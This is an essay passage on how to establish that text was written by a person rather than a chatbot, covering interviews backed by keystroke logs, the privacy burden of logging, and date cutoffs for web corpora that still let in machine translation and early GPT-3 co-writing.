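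Honest writers may also be unable to say where their words came from. They rarely remember choosing a word like "on" before "Thursday", and people who write with AI may not even know which words were theirs. In the editor that Zhang and colleagues built, suggestions appear in grey and turn black, like the rest of the text, once the writer accepts them. The researchers note that when a program's words blend into a draft this way, users may have trouble tracking where each part came from.

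Questioning the writer is more useful when the judge also has a log of the writing. The judge can pick a place where the writer stopped for a minute or deleted a paragraph, and ask what happened there before showing her the record. If she wrote the passage, she has a fair chance of remembering what she cut, whereas someone who only studied the final version would have to guess, unless she also staged the deletion. A detailed answer that matches the log is strong evidence in her favour, but a poor answer shouldn't count for much against her, especially if she wrote the passage a year ago.

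Davalos and Zhang propose a similar conversation, in which teacher and student go through the timeline together. They say an alarm from a log can start this conversation but can never prove that somebody cheated.

### Privacy and burden

A keystroke log contains much more than a jury needs. It preserves every sentence the writer deleted, and it can be used to identify her. Mehta and colleagues cite research in which 100 key presses were enough to identify one person among 1,000. In *Turnitin Attempts to Solve AI Cheating*, the software company Evisions asks how long a university must keep Clarity's recordings, whether students may see their own, and what happens to the data if the university stops paying for the product.

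Logging may also change how people feel about writing. Roh and colleagues describe a programming course whose students had to hand in keystroke logs with their work. Logging slightly reduced plagiarism, and students reported being less tempted to plagiarise. Most approved of the system, but some felt anxious or worried about their privacy. In *Process Tracking Is Not the Answer*, Potkalitsky objects to the whole idea because it treats students as untrustworthy until they prove their innocence.

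That objection is strong against logging everybody all the time, but weaker when a prize has a few finalists and a lot of money to give away. Even then, requiring a log would shut out people who write by hand and could penalise those who dictate because of a disability. A fairer rule would let entrants choose among drafts, notes, logs and an interview, and require the jury to delete what it received once the dispute was over.

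Some logs are less intrusive. Davalos and Zhang could recognise simulated pasting of computer code from the size of the changes every 15 to 45 seconds, without reading the code. Such a log protects the writer's privacy, but it contains no words, so a judge can't use it to apply the causal rule to any particular word. Davalos and Zhang also want organisers to tell writers in advance what a log records, show them the same timeline the judge sees, and measure false alarms in different groups before using the system.

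Another way to avoid these problems is to stop enforcing the rule where it matters less. In *False flags and broken trust*, the University of Sydney explains that it lets students use AI in "open" assignments as long as they acknowledge it.

### Text that comes without records

Corpus builders can't use any of these methods on web pages. As Thibault and Sorokin point out, software has to collect keystroke data during the writing, because nobody can extract it from a finished document. Web pages also don't include any prompts used to write them, and corpus builders can't contact most of the people who wrote them.

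The usual substitute is a date cutoff, as in G-reen's corpus of pages from before 2022. This works best with an archived copy of the web, because a copy made in 2021 can't contain text from 2024. On a live page, someone can put a false date or rewrite old text with a chatbot without changing the date. The method takes few resources, doesn't invade anyone's privacy and excludes nearly all chatbot prose.

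Researchers rely on dates in the same way even when they have logs. Davalos and Zhang use 5.1 million keystrokes from programming students in 2019 as a sample of purely human typing. They say that every keystroke is necessarily human because the course took place before language models were in general use.

"Before chatbots" doesn't mean "before machines chose words", though. Several kinds of machine help are older than any likely cutoff:

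- Spellcheckers are much older than chatbots, but most of their corrections do little harm to a corpus.
- Predictive keyboards were already supplying words like "meet", and nobody can now find them.
- Machine translation is the most serious leak. The author of a translated page chose the original words, but a program chose every word of the translation, so a page can pass the cutoff without containing a single word that a person selected.
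- Early language models were already in use. The *CoAuthor* paper appeared in January 2022, so a builder who drew the line at ChatGPT's release that November would accept its stories as human, although GPT-3 supplied more than a quarter of the text.

Ghostwriting gets through as well, but this matters only to someone who needs the named author's own words.

A corpus builder can keep out some translated text by dropping pages that exist in many languages, at the risk of losing some originals. She can also choose an earlier cutoff, but that leaves less text and makes it more out of date. Even a corpus that ends in 2021 contains nothing about later events and no words coined since.

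Records of how new text was written can only be collected as people write it. *CoAuthor* paid its writers $2.50 for a session that produced 418 words on average. At that rate, a billion words would cost about $6 million and a trillion words about $6 billion, not including the cost of checking the logs. A builder could afford a modest collection of human writing with known origins to test her filters, but replacing the web this way would be far too expensive.
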